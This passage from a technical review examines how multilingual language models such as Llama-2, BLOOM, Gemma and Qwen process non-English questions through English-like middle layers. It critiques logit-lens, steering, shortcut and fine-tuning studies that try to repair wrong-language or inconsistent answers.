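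When Llama-2 answered correctly, the correct word in the target language and its English equivalent both began to rise in rank around layer 12. From layer 28, the English word fell while the target-language word kept rising. When the model answered a question correctly in English but wrongly in another language, the correct answer again rose in the middle layers, but a wrong answer overtook it near the end. For example, when asked in Chinese for the capital of West Germany, Llama-2 answered Berlin, although the correct answer, Bonn, had ranked higher in earlier layers.

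The researchers selected these cases with an output-based test, so they already knew that the model could answer the questions in English. The lens then located the error. Because the cases were selected this way, the curves can't show how common this failure is among all wrong answers.

To repair the errors, the researchers replaced the last layers with a linear shortcut, which estimates the final hidden state from the state *h* at an earlier layer:

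$$f(h) = \beta W h + b$$

The matrix *W* is an average of derivatives, much like the one in the Jacobian lens, *b* is a constant vector, and β corrects the size of the change. They fitted one shortcut per language on questions that the model had answered correctly, using 25 per type of fact. The table gives the average accuracy in percent:

| Model | Original | Shortcut | Fine-tuning | Translating the question into English and the answer back |
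|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 71.5 | 76.1 | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| BLOOM-560M | 43.2 | 51.7 | 31.7 | 28.0 |

The share of correct answers that languages have in common also rose, by about 5 points in Llama-2 and 6 in BLOOM. These results come from an intervention, so they are stronger evidence than the rank curves. They show that the earlier state contains enough information to answer some questions that the model gets wrong.

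It is less clear that the shortcut repairs a failed switch from English to another language. English answers need no such switch, yet their accuracy rose by 11.4 points in BLOOM, more than the 7.9-point average for the languages the method was meant to help. Llama-2's results fit the explanation better. English gained 3.7 points, the non-English average was 4.7, and Chinese and Japanese gained the most, at more than 7 points each.

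Some of the improvement may come from *b*, which can push the model towards the kinds of answers in the fitting data. BLOOM's accuracy on questions about continents rose from 19 to 56 percent, and there are only a few continents to choose from. Fitting a shortcut on unrelated questions would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

In Llama-2 the shortcut starts at layer 30, but according to the rank curves the switch begins at layer 28, so the shortcut skips only the very end of the switch. The researchers searched for the layer, β and number of fitting examples that gave the highest accuracy, and their final test covers all the facts, including those used for fitting. The model already answered the fitting examples correctly, so they can't have produced the gain themselves, but tuning the settings may have made the gain look larger.

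They also tried translating the lens's top token at layer 30 into the target language, but this gave only 13.9 percent accuracy in Llama-2. Layer 30 is a poor choice for this test because the English word's probability has already begun to fall by then. Still, the result shows that a lens reading does not always provide a usable answer.

### Model size and inconsistent answers

The translation-barrier account implies that a model would do better if it could translate the answers it finds in English into the target language. In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) look at an earlier stage and argue that models answer inconsistently across languages because they process questions in a separate space for each language instead of a shared one close to English.

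The experiments tested three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 on multiple-choice questions about reading comprehension (Belebele), general knowledge (mMMLU) and everyday situations (mHellaSwag). Every question appeared in several languages, and the models answered with a letter. A model is consistent across two languages if it ranks the answer choices in a similar order in both.

At every fourth layer, they used the lens to score the full text of each answer choice in both the language of the question and English, then compared the total scores of the two versions. In the smaller models, English scored higher in the middle layers. In Gemma 27B, the language of the question scored higher from layer 22 onward, well before the final layer.

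Lim and colleagues suggest that larger models have enough capacity to store and process knowledge separately in each language. However, their results don't closely follow model size. Within Qwen2.5, the language of the question overtakes English at about layer 4 in the 7-billion-parameter model and layer 40 in the 32-billion-parameter model, much later even relative to the number of layers. The largest Llama-2 model goes through English as the smaller ones do, and Gemma-2-27B had the highest rate of English equivalents in Schut and colleagues' study.

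The prompt may explain the conflict over Gemma. It lists the answer choices in the language of the question, so the model can copy that version but not the English one. Suppose each version has five tokens. If the first token in the question's language has a probability of only 0.01, but copying gives each later token a probability of 0.90, the average is 0.72. An English version with 0.30 for every token averages 0.30. The version in the question's language scores higher, even though English was far ahead at the only position that precedes the answer. Larger models may start copying in earlier layers. Repeating the test without listing the choices would show whether copying explains the conflict.

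### Does staying close to English improve the answers?

Lim and colleagues report that languages with a stronger lean towards the language of the question generally had less accurate and less consistent answers. These are the correlations with consistency for Qwen2.5:

| Model size | Belebele (122 languages) | mMMLU (15) | mHellaSwag (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| 7 billion | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
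| 32 billion | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

The relation is strongest in the test with the fewest languages. It is absent for the largest model in the test with the most languages and for Gemma 9B on mHellaSwag.

Differences in training data could produce these correlations without any effect of latent language. A model answers less accurately in a language that is rare in its training data. Its tokenizer also tends to split that language's words into more pieces, and the later pieces are easier to predict, which would raise the score of the original text relative to English. Comparing questions within one language would largely avoid this problem. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues propose an index of how closely a model aligns each question with English, so that researchers can relate alignment to the model's answer to that question.

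Lim and colleagues also tested their explanation by steering the model. For each language, they took 50 questions, subtracted the average hidden state of the original versions from that of the English versions, and added the difference to the hidden state of the last prompt token in new questions. In Gemma 2B, this raised accuracy and made the answers more consistent with those to the English questions. Accuracy rose most when the difference was multiplied by two to three. Steering in the opposite direction clearly lowered accuracy.

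On Belebele, Latin-script languages with low initial accuracy benefited most. The gains on mMMLU were less notable, and larger models benefited less overall. In Qwen 32B, steering on mMMLU and mHellaSwag could improve consistency while lowering accuracy. Making answers agree with the English ones is useful only where the English ones are right.

The steering results are causal evidence that the added direction affects the answers. But the direction may reflect how well the model understands the question as well as its language, since models usually understand English questions better. Steering Swahili questions towards Spanish instead of English would help to separate the two. If Spanish worked equally well, the benefit wouldn't be specific to English.

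Asking the same question in two languages reveals the inconsistency without the lens. The obvious baseline for the repair is translating the question into English first, which adds a step but needs no access to hidden states.

Combining several responses can also improve answers without examining the model's internals. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the gap between languages to greater variation in the target-language responses, and combining responses raised their transfer scores by up to 12 points. Sampling several responses is also a simple check to run before any layer analysis. If the Hungarian question yields "Bécs" in six samples out of ten, the model can express the answer, and taking the most common response will fix the error. If it yields "Graz" every time, more sampling won't help, and examining the layers may be worthwhile.

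### Answers in the wrong language

Tamo and colleagues measured correctness and output language separately, which identifies wrong-language answers without the lens. When the instructions and questions were in Spanish, Qwen-3-32B answered only 0.3 percent of MMLU questions in Spanish, but it got 76 percent of all the questions right, almost the same as in English. BLOOM-7.1B used the requested language more often but rarely solved the task.

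They also tested prompts with English instructions and a question in another language. Qwen answered in the language of the question only 8 percent of the time across five languages. Some of these cases are debatable, since a user who writes instructions in English might well want an English answer.

The lens readings suggested where to intervene. In Qwen-3-32B, English dominated until about layer 55, after which the target language became more probable. Hidden states for the same question in different languages also began to diverge there. Tamo and colleagues therefore fine-tuned only the last few layers, using business questions with worked reasoning in the language of the question. They compared this with tuning the whole model and tuning randomly chosen layers. The table shows the results for Qwen on other MMLU subjects, with English instructions:

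| Tuned layers | Answers in the question's language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 60.5% |
| All | 99.9% | 78.8% |
| Last few | 99.6% | 74.4% |
| Random | 98.3% | 1.7% |

Tuning only the last layers, which hold 1.5 billion of the model's 32 billion parameters, fixed the output language almost as well as tuning the whole model. It also worked on mathematics and reading questions, which were not in the training data. This is the largest repair in any of these studies, and it shows that changing the last layers is enough to control the output language.

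The comparison with random layers doesn't show that the last layers are the only suitable ones to tune. Tuning random layers also produced the right language on this test, but it destroyed the model's ability to answer. Since tuning all layers didn't do this, the damage may be due more to the training procedure than to what individual layers do. A block of neighbouring middle layers of the same size would be a better control.

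Before tuning, Qwen got only 6.4 percent of Arabic MMLU questions right when the whole prompt was in Arabic. Guessing among four choices would give 25 percent, so many of the answers were probably in a form that the scoring didn't accept. Training on worked examples could correct the form of the answers as well as their language, and this may account for part of the rise in accuracy.

Tamo and colleagues repeated the lens and similarity analyses after tuning to check that the middle layers still worked as before. The similarity check couldn't have failed, because the middle layers were frozen and come before the tuned ones, so the same prompt must produce the same hidden states there. The model still solved the tasks, which is better evidence that tuning did little harm.

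The lens didn't determine how many layers to tune, either. Tamo and colleagues tried tuning the last one to five layers and chose the number by language use and accuracy. They settled on one layer for BLOOM. For Qwen, the main text gives two layers and the appendix gives three; three fits the stated 1.5 billion parameters better. These are all far fewer than the layers after layer 55, where the readings showed the target language emerging. The same search, starting from the last layer, could have found the same repair without the lens.
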